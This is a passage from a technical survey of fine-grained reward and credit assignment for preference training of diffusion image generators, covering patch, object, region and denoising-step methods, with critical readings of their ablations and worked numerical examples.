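In personalised image generation, a user supplies a picture of a particular object, such as their dog, and the model has to put the same dog in a new scene. A program can score patches of the generated image without human labels by comparing their details with the user's picture. *PatchDPO* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) bases a training method on this idea.

The first step was to create pairs of reference and generated images. ChatGPT wrote prompts that named an object and a background, and Stable Diffusion generated a reference image with a simple background for each prompt. The personalisation model then generated its own version from each reference. The single-object dataset contains 50,000 images.

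The next step scores each patch of the generated object. A pretrained vision network $f$ turns both images into grids of feature vectors, one per patch. The quality of the patch in row $h$ and column $w$ is its best match anywhere in the reference:

$$q(h,w) = \max_{i,j}\; \cos\big(f(x_{\text{gen}})[h,w],\; f(x_{\text{ref}})[i,j]\big)$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. Searching the whole reference allows the dog to move within the frame, but it also makes the score a weak measure of how the dog's parts are arranged. A dog with two left ears could score well on both ears, because both can match the same ear in the reference. A correctly drawn flank might score badly if the reference shows only the dog's face.

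#### Repairing the patch scorer

The score depends on how well the network matches patches. Huang and colleagues tested this matching on HPatches, a dataset of images that show the same scene from different viewpoints, with known correspondences between patches. Features from the last layer of their network gave the right match 68.4% of the time, compared with 76.4% for features from the fourth of its twelve layers, without any retraining. Networks trained to classify images tend to summarise large areas in their later layers, so a feature vector there describes much more than its own patch.

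They then fine-tuned the network without labels. If an image is rotated or flipped, the features of each patch should move with it and otherwise stay the same. With $T$ for such a transformation and $f_0$ for the original network, the loss is

$$\|T(f(x)) - f(T(x))\|^2 + \|f(x) - f_0(x)\|^2$$

The second term keeps the network from forgetting what it had learned. After this training, the seventh layer was the most accurate, at 83.7%, and Huang and colleagues used it to score patches.

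#### The weighted loss

Training uses the ordinary denoising error with a weight on each patch. Let $\varepsilon$ be the noise added to an image and $\hat\varepsilon$ the model's prediction of it. The quality scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, are $\tilde q_{\text{gen}}$ for the generated image and $\tilde q_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference, whose patches the method scores by searching for them in the generated image. The loss is

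$$\big\|\tilde q_{\text{gen}} \odot (\varepsilon_{\text{gen}} - \hat\varepsilon_{\text{gen}})\big\|^2 + \big\|(1-\tilde q_{\text{ref}}) \odot (\varepsilon_{\text{ref}} - \hat\varepsilon_{\text{ref}})\big\|^2$$

where $\odot$ multiplies patch by patch. Suppose the generated dog has a good ear, with a score of 0.9, and a bad paw, with a score of 0.2. The weights sit inside the square, so the model learns the ear from the generated image with an effective weight of 0.81 and the paw with 0.04. If the reference's paw also scores 0.2, the model learns the correct paw from the reference with an effective weight of 0.64.

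Despite its name, PatchDPO isn't a form of DPO. It has no rejected image or frozen copy of the model, and its patch weights are never negative. The model only learns less from low-quality patches, though Huang and colleagues describe this as penalising them. This avoids one risk of judging patches separately, because a mistaken score can't push the model away from a good patch.

#### What the ablation isolates

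Huang and colleagues compared several ways of training the same model. DINO similarity measures how closely the features of a generated image match those of photographs of the object. Real photographs of the same object score 0.774.

| Training | DINO similarity |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.692 |
| Plain training on natural images | 0.658 |
| Plain training on the new data | 0.708 |
| Diffusion-DPO on the new data | 0.676 |
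| PatchDPO, scorer with 68.4% matching accuracy | 0.719 |
| PatchDPO, scorer with 83.7% matching accuracy | 0.727 |

Plain training on the new data gains 0.016 over the original model, which is 46% of the full method's 0.035 gain. The remaining 0.019 is not all due to patch scores, because PatchDPO's loss also trains the model to reproduce the reference image, which plain training on generated images doesn't do. A run with both loss terms and equal weights on all patches would show how much the scores matter, but the ablation doesn't include one.

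The measure also resembles the reward. PatchDPO favours patches whose features match the reference, and DINO similarity measures how closely the image's features match those of pictures of the same object. The networks differ, but a model could improve on both by copying the reference more literally. The measured match to the text prompt did not fall, staying at 0.292, the same as with plain training on the new data.

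Huang and colleagues blame Diffusion-DPO's poor result on its whole-image labels. The labels may be partly responsible, but the rise in denoising errors seen in the Diffusion-SDPO experiments would also lower similarity, however fine-grained the labels were.

The two PatchDPO rows compare rewards with different amounts of noise. The weaker scorer produced 58% of the better scorer's gain over plain training, even though it mismatched nearly a third of patches in the HPatches test. The scorers use different layers as well as different training, so the better scorer's extra 0.008 can't be credited to self-supervised training alone.

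### Preferences between objects

Most prompts come without a reference picture, so *Towards Fine-Grained Attribution* (2026) uses a method called IAPO to compare matching objects in the two images of a preference pair. To produce the labels, a vision-language model lists objects that appear in both images, a detector draws boxes around them, and a vision-language model picks the better crop of each object based on whether it has the right structure, looks natural and is attractive.

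If both images show an eagle and the rejected image has the better one, the object label conflicts with the image label, and Diffusion-DPO would train the model towards the worse eagle. IAPO multiplies the loss inside both eagle boxes by a weight $w_{\text{neg}}$. A weight of 0, which removes the conflicting eagles from training, worked best. Training became unstable and failed to converge with a weight of −1, which would reverse the preference inside the boxes. IAPO therefore uses the object labels only to decide where the image label applies.

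Papernotes' *Towards Fine-Grained Attribution*, a third-party summary of the paper, reports a total of 1.2 million object pairs with a conflict rate of 46.3%, and concludes that nearly half of the training signal is problematic. But a judge that guessed at random would disagree with the image labels 50% of the time, so a rate of 46.3% could mean that image labels reveal little about single objects, that the automatic judge is unreliable, or both. Human judgements on a sample of the same crops would help distinguish these explanations.

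The object labels alone made a small difference. IAPO ignores them when $w_{\text{neg}}$ is 1. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, lowering $w_{\text{neg}}$ from 1 to 0 raised the average aesthetic score from 5.74 to 5.78 and PickScore from 21.52 to 21.58. According to Papernotes, InPO, the image-level method on which IAPO builds, had an aesthetic score of 5.66, so most of IAPO's lead over InPO on that measure did not come from the object labels.

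The comparison on SDXL used the same settings for IAPO and InPO, with two random seeds and three sets of prompts. IAPO scored higher in all six combinations of seed and prompt set on aesthetics, PickScore and another preference model, mostly by small margins. On CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, it scored lower in four of the six. The judge's instructions may explain this, because they don't mention the prompt, so a better-looking green apple can beat a plainer red one even if the user asked for red.

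*Towards Fine-Grained Attribution* also reports, in its supplement, that its method trains SDXL 6.25 times as fast as Diffusion-DPO and 1.31 times as fast as InPO. For a first run, a developer would also have to count the computation needed to label a large dataset with vision-language models.

### Pairs that differ in one object

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, create pairs of images whose differences are known in advance. Their method, BiDPO, is for prompts that combine several objects and attributes, such as "a red ball and a blue cube". A generator produces an image, and detection and vision-language models write an accurate caption for it. The pipeline then changes one detail of the caption, and an image editor makes the same change to the image. Finally, an automatic check discards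 captions and images that do not match. Spatial relations are hard to edit, so the pipeline generates both images for these from planned layouts. The dataset has 57,474 original and 94,502 altered images.

BiDPO uses an image and an altered version of it, each with its own caption. It trains the model to denoise each image better with its own caption than with the other's. The loss gets full weight inside the boxes around the affected objects and half weight elsewhere.

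The table shows the results for SDXL on three benchmarks of how well images follow complex prompts.

| Training | T2I-CompBench | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.6 | 53.3 | 73.4 |
| Plain training on the new data | 43.3 | 52.3 | 73.2 |
| Diffusion-DPO on pairs of images | 45.6 | 53.0 | 75.7 |
| BiDPO without region weights | 53.1 | 60.7 | 77.5 |
| BiDPO with region weights | 54.4 | 62.1 | 78.8 |

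The region weights added 1.3 to 1.4 points on each benchmark, which was 12% of the total gain on T2I-CompBench, 16% on GenEval and 24% on DPG-Bench. Most of the gain came from comparing right and wrong captions for both versions of an image.

The weighting should contribute little here. When the noisy image is the same and the two captions differ only in the colour of the ball, the model's predictions for the background should be nearly the same, so the background terms largely cancel before any weighting. Extra weight on the corrected words in *RLHF-V* made little difference for the same reason. *The Preference is in the Details* also creates pairs with a deliberate difference, by damaging high-quality images in controlled ways, and reports gains of up to 13% in win rate on an aesthetic score. A developer who can make such pairs will probably benefit more from them than from adding region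 weights to ordinary pairs.

### Limiting where the model may change

Local labels can also protect the parts of an image that have no flaws. *Focus-N-Fix* (Xing, Saha and colleagues) starts from DRaFT, which improves a generator by following the gradient of a reward model back through the last denoising steps. DRaFT can change anything in the image that raises the reward. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained to avoid visual flaws changed the shape of a power drill and added hands instead of repairing the faulty part.

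Focus-N-Fix generates two images from the same prompt and the same initial noise, $\hat I_0$ with the original model and $\hat I$ with the model in training. It finds the problem regions $M$ in the original image, where $M$ is 1 inside them and 0 elsewhere, and maximises

$$r(\hat I, c) - \lambda\,\big\|(1-M) \odot (\hat I_0 - \hat I)\big\|$$

The reward $r$ still scores the whole image for prompt $c$. The other term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises any change outside the problem regions. After training, the model needs no heatmaps to generate images.

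Xing and colleagues took the regions for visual flaws from the RichHF-18K model. For unwanted sexual content, they had only a classifier that scores whole images, so they used its gradients to find the pixels that most affected the score. This gradient method needs no local labels, so it is easy to try with any reward model of this kind.

In the human study, 11 raters per prompt compared each method's image with one from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. A score of +1 means every rater preferred the new image, and −1 means every rater preferred the original.

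| Training goal | Method | Goal achieved | Fewer visual flaws | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer visual flaws | DRaFT | 0.207 | Same as goal | 0.012 |
| Fewer visual flaws | Focus-N-Fix | 0.294 | Same as goal | 0.100 |
| Less sexual content | DRaFT | 0.361 | −0.097 | −0.146 |
| Less sexual content | Focus-N-Fix | 0.479 | 0.042 | 0.004 |

Focus-N-Fix did better than DRaFT at both goals and avoided the side effects. For each goal, Xing and colleagues had chosen 100 prompts on which the original model visibly failed, so even an unrelated image would often have looked better. This choice inflates the scores of both methods, but it should favour DRaFT because DRaFT changes images more.

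The restriction can also limit the improvement in the targeted reward. On SDXL, DRaFT raised the automatic safety reward by 0.33, compared with 0.21 for Focus-N-Fix. But DRaFT reduced the measured match to the prompt by 0.031, while Focus-N-Fix increased it by 0.013. A developer who cares mainly about removing unsafe content might accept the weaker match to the prompt.

### Composition and style

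No patch can show that a picture is badly balanced or in the wrong style. Local rewards can also reduce the influence of any existing whole-image signal by giving more weight to local details.

The BiDPO experiments provide weak evidence of this. Liu and colleagues didn't use region weights for counting or spatial relations, because these need attention to the whole image. On T2I-CompBench, the weights raised the scores for colour, shape and texture by 2 to 3 points each, but spatial relations rose by only 0.2 and counting fell by 0.5. On DPG-Bench, adding the weights lowered the "Global" score from 85.5 to 83.9 and raised the score for objects from 84.2 to 85.3. The drop in the "Global" score could be chance, since the tables give one result per method, and the score remained above the original model's 82.4.

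IAPO's judge receives each object as a separate crop, so it can't penalise a well-drawn eagle for being too large or in the wrong corner. The image-level label still applies outside the conflicting boxes, so training still favours good composition to some extent.

Several methods address the problem by keeping a whole-image reward alongside the local ones. DenseFlow-GRPO adds the two at every position. *SpatialFlow-GRPO* (2026), a method for image editing, warns that local scores alone can weaken composition, naturalness and the identity of the subject. It mixes the advantages of region $r$ and the whole image:

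$$A_r^{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,A^{\text{whole}} + \alpha\,A_r$$

Training starts with a small $\alpha$ and increases it gradually. Suppose a robot's digits have an advantage of +1.2 but the image as a whole is badly composed and has an advantage of −0.8. The digits' combined advantage is −0.4 at $\alpha = 0.2$ and +0.8 at $\alpha = 0.8$. The schedule lets the generator learn the overall picture before the details. SCANNER makes a similar shift while generating each image, which matches the order in which layout and details appear. It also penalises changes to the background more heavily, which can preserve a good scene but not improve a poor one.

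Xing and colleagues suggest training in two stages, first using ordinary DRaFT with a reward for style or aesthetics, then applying Focus-N-Fix to local flaws. Since the second stage changes little outside the problem regions, it should preserve most of the improvement from the first. Both approaches depend on a whole-image reward that can detect good composition.

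## Spreading one image score over regions and denoising steps

Allocation maps, which spread the score for a whole image unevenly over its parts, take their weights from the generator itself or from a freely available vision network. Two of the methods below add less than 2% to an image generator's training time. When results improve, it can be hard to tell whether the cause is that the weights fell on the parts responsible for the score, because the weights may also change the overall size of the updates.

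### Three ways to choose the weights

Suppose an image of a robot has won its comparison and consists of four patches: legible digits, a malformed left hand, a well-drawn head and some sky. The invented inputs below show how each method would weight the patches.

ViPO, the method of Ni and colleagues, looks for the main subject of the finished image. A pretrained vision network, usually DINOv2, turns each patch into a list of features. Principal component analysis then finds the three directions in which these features vary most across the image. If $z_j(p)$ is the position of patch $p$ along direction $j$, and $\lambda_j$ is the share of the variance that this direction explains, the weight is

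$$M(p) = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \lambda_j\, \frac{\max z_j - z_j(p)}{\max z_j - \min z_j}$$

followed by some smoothing. Patches with low positions get high weights because, according to Ni and colleagues, they often contain the salient content. This is a rule of thumb, since the direction of a principal component is mathematically arbitrary and reversing it would favour the background. The formula also uses neither the prompt nor the reward. With a single direction that explains 80% of the variance, and positions of −3, −2, −2 and 1, the four patches get weights of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.

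*STAR* uses the generator's own attention between prompt words and latent locations. Let $H_t(u)$ be the average attention between location $u$ and the key words of the prompt at denoising step $t$. The weight is

$$C_t(u) = 1 + (\lambda - 1)\,\frac{H_t(u) - \min H_t}{\max H_t - \min H_t}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the maximum. If $\lambda$ is 3 and the patches have attention of 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, their weights are 3, 1.5, 2 and 1. STAR computes a new map at each denoising step, so the weights follow objects as they take shape. But the weights run from 1 to $\lambda$ at every step, so STAR doesn't deliberately favour some steps over others.

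ToPO, the method of Xu and colleagues, takes its weights from the preference pair. The frozen reference model, which Diffusion-DPO needs anyway, tries to denoise both images after the developer has added the same noise to each. If its squared errors at location $s$ are $e^+(s)$ and $e^-(s)$, the evidence there is the gap

$$D(s) = |e^+(s) - e^-(s)|$$

averaged over four noise levels. Errors of 0.1 and 0.4 give a gap of 0.3 whichever image won. ToPO scales the gaps to sum to 1 and averages them with uniform weights, which gives $w(s)$.

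Two images of the same prompt differ almost everywhere, so ToPO then uses attention to favour differences related to the prompt. Each word gets a weight $v_k$ that is larger if more of the gap lies where the model attends to that word in the preferred image. With $a_k(s)$ for the attention between word $k$ and location $s$, the final map is

$$W(s) = \frac{w(s)\,B(s)}{\mathrm{mean}(w B)}, \qquad B(s) = \sum_k a_k(s)\, v_k$$

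Dividing by the mean keeps the average weight at 1. With gaps of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, and values of $B$ of 2, 1, 1 and 0.5, the four patches get weights of 2.11, 0.84, 0.63 and 0.42. A similar calculation without the attention step gives a weight for each denoising step.

The attention step works better for some words than others. In a test by Xu and colleagues with 300 controlled cases, words for the requested colour, shape or texture got 26% to 40% more weight than other content words. Words for counts and spatial relations got slightly less weight than the others, though this difference could be due to chance.

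### A bad patch in a winning image

The table shows these weights applied to a winning image with an advantage of +1. DPO does not use advantages, so the ToPO column instead shows how strongly training favours each patch of the preferred image.

| Patch | Whole-output reward | ViPO | STAR | ToPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, legible | +1 | +0.8 | +3 | +2.11 |
| Left hand, malformed | +1 | +0.6 | +1.5 | +0.84 |
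| Head, well drawn | +1 | +0.6 | +2 | +0.63 |
| Sky | +1 | 0 | +1 | +0.42 |
| Average | +1 | +0.5 | +1.88 | +1 |

Because no weight is negative, all three methods reward the malformed hand, and STAR rewards it more than ordinary training would. If the image had lost, every sign would flip and training would penalise the well-drawn head.

A map can still make training more efficient. Suppose the score depends only on the digits, and a parameter affects all four patches through independent gradients of equal size. The other three patches then add only noise to the update. With equal weights, they add three times as much variance as the digits do, but with the ToPO weights they add only 0.29 times as much. If the score instead depended only on the hand, the same weights would make the other patches add about 7 times as much variance as the hand, up from 3 times with equal weights. A map therefore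 helps only if it reduces the weight of the parts that didn't affect the score, rather than the part that did.

The map does not reduce the other source of noise, which is that the score mixes several parts. If both the digits and the hand affect the score, weighting the hand more heavily increases the useful signal about the hand and the noise from the digits by the same factor.

### ViPO against DanceGRPO

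Ni and colleagues compared ViPO with DanceGRPO, which also adapts GRPO but gives the whole output a single advantage. They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, with HPSv2.1 as the reward. They also scored the images with PickScore and ImageReward, which were not used in training, to test whether the gains carry over to other measures.

| Training | HPSv2.1 (the reward) | PickScore | ImageReward |
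|---|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX) | 0.312 | 22.70 | 1.150 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.320 | 22.60 | 1.039 |
| ViPO | 0.332 | 22.83 | 1.188 |
| ViPO with every weight set to 1 | 0.304 | 22.20 | 0.952 |
| ViPO with less smoothing | 0.306 | 22.48 | 0.953 |
| ViPO with no smoothing | 0.333 | 22.80 | 1.162 |

DanceGRPO raised HPSv2.1, the reward it was trained on, but lowered the other two scores, a sign of reward hacking. ViPO improved all three over the original model, with an HPSv2.1 gain more than twice DanceGRPO's and modest gains on the other two.

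The run with every weight set to 1 did worse than the untrained model, even though it is equivalent in theory to DanceGRPO. Ni and colleagues explain that computing the update separately at each position adds variance when the map has no meaningful structure. They conclude that ViPO's benefit comes from which positions get more weight.

That conclusion is too strong, for two reasons. First, setting every weight to 1 also makes the average update larger, since ViPO's own weights average less than 1 and Ni and colleagues don't describe rescaling them. A constant map with the same average as ViPO's would be a fairer control. Second, the smoothing results are erratic. A little smoothing gave scores close to those of the all-ones map, although both no smoothing and the default, stronger smoothing worked well. There is no obvious reason for this, so it may reflect variation between training runs,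 which would then be as large as the gap between ViPO's map and the all-ones map.

Ni and colleagues also trained with a reward for redness, measured as each pixel's red value minus the average of its green and blue values. Images from DanceGRPO gradually lost their content, and in one case a girl became an unrecognisable shape, while ViPO's images turned red but kept their structure. Every pixel contributes equally to this reward, so a map of the main subject can't show which parts of the image earned it. Smaller updates could also preserve the structure by slowing the damage. Comparing the images at equal redness, instead of at the same training step, would help to test whether this explains the difference.

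On the video generator Wan2.1, ViPO raised the reward model's score for visual quality from 2.62 to 3.55, compared with 3.09 for DanceGRPO. The total score on VBench, a separate video benchmark, was 80.9 before training, 80.8 with DanceGRPO and 81.7 with ViPO. The amount of motion changed most, falling from 52.8 to 45.8 with DanceGRPO and rising to 63.9 with ViPO. Ni and colleagues had to write their own version of DanceGRPO for Wan2.1, so the baseline may not be as well tuned as the original. ViPO took 4.8% more time per training step than DanceGRPO.

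### STAR against Flow-GRPO

STAR builds on Flow-GRPO and uses the same rewards. On GenEval, which checks whether an image has the requested objects, counts, colours and positions, it raised the score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.9759. Flow-GRPO reached 0.95, so STAR removed about half of the remaining errors. The clearest gain was in giving each of several objects the right colour, where the score rose from 0.86 to 0.94. The score for positions fell from 0.99 to 0.98. On text rendering, STAR reached 0.9757, compared with the 0.92 that Liu and colleagues had reported for Flow-GRPO.

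These results don't show that the attention map is responsible for them, because STAR's weights are never below 1. In the four-patch example they average 1.88, so the reward term becomes nearly twice as strong while the KL penalty stays the same. Roughly halving the penalty in Flow-GRPO could produce a similar change without any map. *STAR* reports no run with uniform weights of the same average size or with shuffled weights. Dividing the map by its mean, as ToPO does, would have removed the problem.

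The paper's other comparisons are also inconclusive. Using attention from the generator's early, middle or late layers improved PickScore by similar amounts. This could mean that every layer locates the key words well enough, or that their location matters little. On GenEval, STAR treats everything in the prompt after "a photo of" as one unit, so its map doesn't distinguish a red ball from the blue cube next to it.

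### The controls in ToPO

Xu and colleagues tested the placement of weights more directly. One control gave every location and step the same weight, and another kept ToPO's weights but shuffled them among locations and steps. The table shows single runs on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the checkpoint from which ToPO training started.

| Weights | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
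| Starting checkpoint | 21.18 | 0.282 | 0.642 | 0.488 |
| Uniform | 21.24 | 0.285 | 0.769 | 0.471 |
| Shuffled | 21.38 | 0.290 | 0.741 | 0.493 |
| Full | 21.54 | 0.290 | 0.812 | 0.509 |

Shuffled weights produced nearly half of the PickScore gain over uniform weights and almost all of the HPSv2 gain, but did worse than uniform weights on ImageReward. It isn't clear why uneven weights in random places would help at all, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

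Across three seeds of the full method, the standard deviation was 0.059 for PickScore and 0.015 for ImageReward, which gives a rough estimate of chance variation. If runs with shuffled weights vary as much, the gap between full and shuffled weights is about two standard errors for PickScore and more than three for ImageReward. The placement of the weights therefore probably matters, but it accounts for only part of ToPO's improvement.

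The effects of the spatial and denoising-step weights are harder to separate. Making only the spatial weights uniform lowered PickScore by 0.295, and making only the denoising-step weights uniform lowered it by 0.307. Making both uniform lowered it by 0.305, about as much as either change alone. Perhaps each set of weights helps only when combined with the other, but single runs can't establish this.

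In the paper's most striking comparison, ToPO scores 0.812 on ImageReward and Diffusion-DPO scores 0.250, both on Stable Diffusion 1.5. But ToPO's training began from a checkpoint already fine-tuned on preferred images, which scored 0.642. The map therefore can't explain 70% of the lead over the released Diffusion-DPO model, because that part existed before ToPO's first update.

Xu and colleagues also ran a matched comparison, in which both methods were meant to start from the same checkpoint and train for 500 updates with the same data order. Over three seeds, Diffusion-DPO averaged 0.250 and ToPO 0.813. The Diffusion-DPO result is hard to reconcile with the controls, because it implies that training lowered the score from 0.642 to 0.250, while the run with uniform weights raised it to 0.769. That run differs from Diffusion-DPO mainly in a small extra loss term, and removing this term from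 the full method barely changed ImageReward. The uniform run is therefore a more believable baseline for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

For SDXL, both methods start from the original model, with an ImageReward of 0.744. The table gives averages over three matched pairs of runs.

| Method on SDXL | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.29 | 0.300 | 0.932 | 5.370 | 28.99 |
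| ToPO | 22.25 | 0.314 | 1.030 | 5.355 | 29.50 |

ToPO did better on three measures and slightly worse on two. In a blind study with 16 participants, people preferred ToPO's SDXL images to those from Diffusion-DPO in 63.3% of comparisons. This is reasonable evidence for the method as a whole, but Xu and colleagues ran the uniform and shuffled controls only on Stable Diffusion 1.5. For both generators, the retrained Diffusion-DPO models also score almost exactly the same as the publicly released ones. This is surprising after only 500 updates, and an independent replication would be worthwhile.

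### Favouring the early denoising steps

A map can also spread the score over time. Yang, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *A Dense Reward View on Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion with Preference*, give more weight to the early steps, which settle the outline of the image. Let $\ell_t(x)$ be the log-ratio between the model and its reference at step $t$, counting from pure noise. The loss for a preferred image $x_w$ and a rejected image $x_l$ is

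$$-\log \sigma\Big(C \sum_t p_t\,\big[\ell_t(x_w) - \ell_t(x_l)\big]\Big), \qquad p_t = \frac{\gamma^t}{\sum_{t'} \gamma^{t'}}$$

where $C$ plays the role of $\beta$ in DPO. With 50 steps and $\gamma = 0.9$, the first ten steps get 65% of the weight and the last ten get 1%. With $\gamma = 1$, every step counts equally, as in ordinary DPO.

The title refers to a dense reward because the derivation assumes that each step has its own reward. Training uses the same fixed schedule for every image instead of estimating those rewards.

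Equal weighting ($\gamma = 1$) is a good baseline here because it uses the same code and the weights always sum to 1. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average HPSv2 score was 27.12 before training, 29.04 with equal weights and 30.09 with $\gamma = 0.9$. HPSv2 had also supplied the preference labels, but people chose the $\gamma = 0.9$ images over the equal-weight ones in 65.1% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues tried values of $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 1, so they didn't test a schedule that favours later steps.

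### Comparing candidates at each step

*Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduces step-by-step preference optimisation (SPO), which replaces the label inherited from the final image with a new judgement at each denoising step. SPO starts from a partly denoised latent and takes the next step four times with different random noise. A preference model scores the four results. The best and worst become a pair for the DPO loss at that step, and one of the four, chosen at random, becomes the starting point for the next step.

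Because the candidates share a starting point, they have nearly the same layout and differ mainly in detail. This makes SPO good at improving texture and finish but poor at correcting what the picture contains. In the SPO paper's tests on SDXL, SPO had an aesthetic score of 6.36, compared with 6.02 for Diffusion-DPO. On GenEval, SPO scored 55.2, Diffusion-DPO 59.6, and the original model 53.4.

Diffusion-DPO learns from a fixed set of images, while SPO generates new ones as it trains, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of SPO's step-level labels. D3PO is a closer comparison to SPO because it also generates its own pairs, but it copies the finished image's label to every step. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the same 4,000 prompts, D3PO raised the PickScore from 20.53 to 20.76, and SPO raised it to 21.43.

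### Why half-denoised images are hard to score

Most image reward models expect a finished picture. To use one at an intermediate step, a developer first has to estimate the clean latent from the noisy latent $z_t$ and the predicted noise $\hat\varepsilon$:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

An error in the predicted noise is multiplied by $\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$ in the estimate of the clean image. This factor is 1 when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.5 and about 10 when it is 0.01. At the noisiest steps, many different images are still possible, so the estimate is a blur unlike the images the reward model was trained on. When Liang and colleagues scored these estimates with the standard PickScore model, SPO made the generator worse than before training.

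To solve this, they fine-tuned PickScore on noisy images. They took pairs of finished images with human labels, added the same amount of noise to both, and kept the label. This assumes that noise never changes which image is better, which is often doubtful. Suppose image A won because of its fine detail, although image B matches the prompt more closely. Heavy noise hides the detail and leaves only the rough layout, in which B is better, but the label still marks A as better.

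*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) estimates how common such conflicts are in the Pick-a-Pic dataset. Nearly half of the winning images had a lower aesthetic score than the images they beat, and about 40% had a lower CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches the prompt. More than 70% of winners scored lower on at least one of the two. Automatic scores are imperfect, so these figures probably overstate the number of real conflicts.

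The paper's own method, latent preference optimisation (LPO), changes both the scorer and its training data. The scorer is a diffusion model, already trained on latents at every noise level, so it needs no estimate of the clean image. Its training data excludes pairs whose winner scores lower than the loser on CLIP or on a second test of prompt match, or much lower on aesthetics. This leaves about 169,000 of 512,000 pairs. LPO then follows SPO's procedure, but skips candidates whose scores are too close.

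The two methods gave opposite results for the noisiest steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Steps used in training | PickScore with SPO | PickScore with LPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 20.53 | 20.56 |
| All except roughly the noisiest quarter | 21.43 | 21.02 |
| All | 19.77 | 21.69 |

Including the noisiest steps in SPO training made the model worse than no training at all, but with LPO those steps contributed the most, and training on them alone reached 21.54. This fits the results of Yang and colleagues and suggests that the early steps are valuable but that SPO's scorer can't score them accurately. LPO's result may also be partly due to fewer pairs at the later steps passing its threshold for a clear difference.

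LPO also avoids SPO's weakness at matching the prompt. The table shows results for SDXL, all from the LPO paper. The hours include training the reward model.

| Method | PickScore | Aesthetic score | GenEval | A100 GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original SDXL) | 21.65 | 5.92 | 49.4 | – |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.22 | 5.94 | 57.8 | 2,560 |
| SPO | 22.70 | 6.34 | 50.5 | 234 |
| LPO | 22.86 | 6.36 | 59.3 | 92 |

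Estimates of the compute used by Diffusion-DPO differ, with the SPO paper putting it at 4,800 GPU hours. Even the lower estimate is far above the compute used by either step-level method. Some of LPO's advantage comes from cleaner data. Without the data filter, its GenEval score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 48.4 to 45.7, though its PickScore of 21.49 was still above the 21.22 that the same paper reports for SPO.

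The SDXL version of the LPO scorer agreed with 67.4% of human choices on clean images and 69.3% on slightly noisy ones, compared with 71.9% for PickScore. These figures don't cover the noisiest steps, where the LPO scorer's advantage should be greatest. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) also builds a reward model from a diffusion model, but it treats a preference label as less certain when the images are noisier. This seems more realistic than assuming the label is equally reliable at every step.

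### Rewarding a step for its effect on the score

In GRPO, the simplest way to credit a step is to measure how much it changes the score. If $r_t$ is the score attached to the latent with $t$ steps remaining, the step that follows earns

$$g_t = r_{t-1} - r_t$$

Rewarding each denoising step for how much it changes the image's score is the same idea as rewarding a reasoning step for how much it changes the chance of success. The gains add up to the final score minus the starting score. Unlike an allocation map, this method can give a harmful step a negative reward even when the image scores well overall.

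*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) obtains $r_t$ with little computation by scoring the estimated clean image with PickScore. In one example, two images for the same prompt both end with a reward of about 0.90, but their scores dip at different steps. Flow-GRPO would treat the two sequences almost identically, while the stepwise method penalises each dip. Savani and colleagues report that their method learns faster than Flow-GRPO and reaches a higher final reward.

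Some of those dips may come from the scorer instead of the generator. Suppose the true scores are 0.50, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.90, but a blurred estimate lowers the third to 0.40. The true gains are 0.20, 0.05 and 0.15. The measured gains are 0.20, −0.30 and 0.50, which still total 0.40, but training penalises a harmless step and gives the next one too much credit. If each score has an independent random error with variance $s^2$, the error in each gain between two noisy scores has variance $2s^2$, so it can easily exceed the small true gains.

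*DenseGRPO* (2026) avoids blurred estimates by denoising each intermediate latent all the way to a finished image. Flow-matching models can do this without randomness, so each latent leads to exactly one final image, which an ordinary reward model can score. This method is more reliable but takes more computation. With ten denoising steps, finishing the image from the starting noise and from each of the nine intermediate latents takes 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 extra steps, if every completion uses the same step size. Each image also needs ten more reward evaluations.

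*Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2025) gets a similar effect by restricting the randomness. Flow-GRPO adds random noise throughout generation, so a difference between two final scores could come from any step. Zhou and colleagues add noise at only one step at a time and keep the rest of the process deterministic. If four images share everything up to that step and then score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, the noise added there must have caused the differences. The whole-image score can therefore serve as a fair score for that step, even though the reward model scores only finished images.

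A choice of noise might score well only because of how the remaining steps were spaced. The method therefore finishes each image with several step sizes and combines the resulting advantages. Zhou and colleagues report better results than existing versions of GRPO for flow models, both on the rewards used in training and on others.

Other methods share the early part of generation and then branch, as TreeRL does for text. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), one of them, TreeGRPO, trains 2.4 times as fast as the baseline without losing quality. BranchGRPO puts more branches at the steps where the choice of noise changes the final reward most.

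## Labelling video by segment or region

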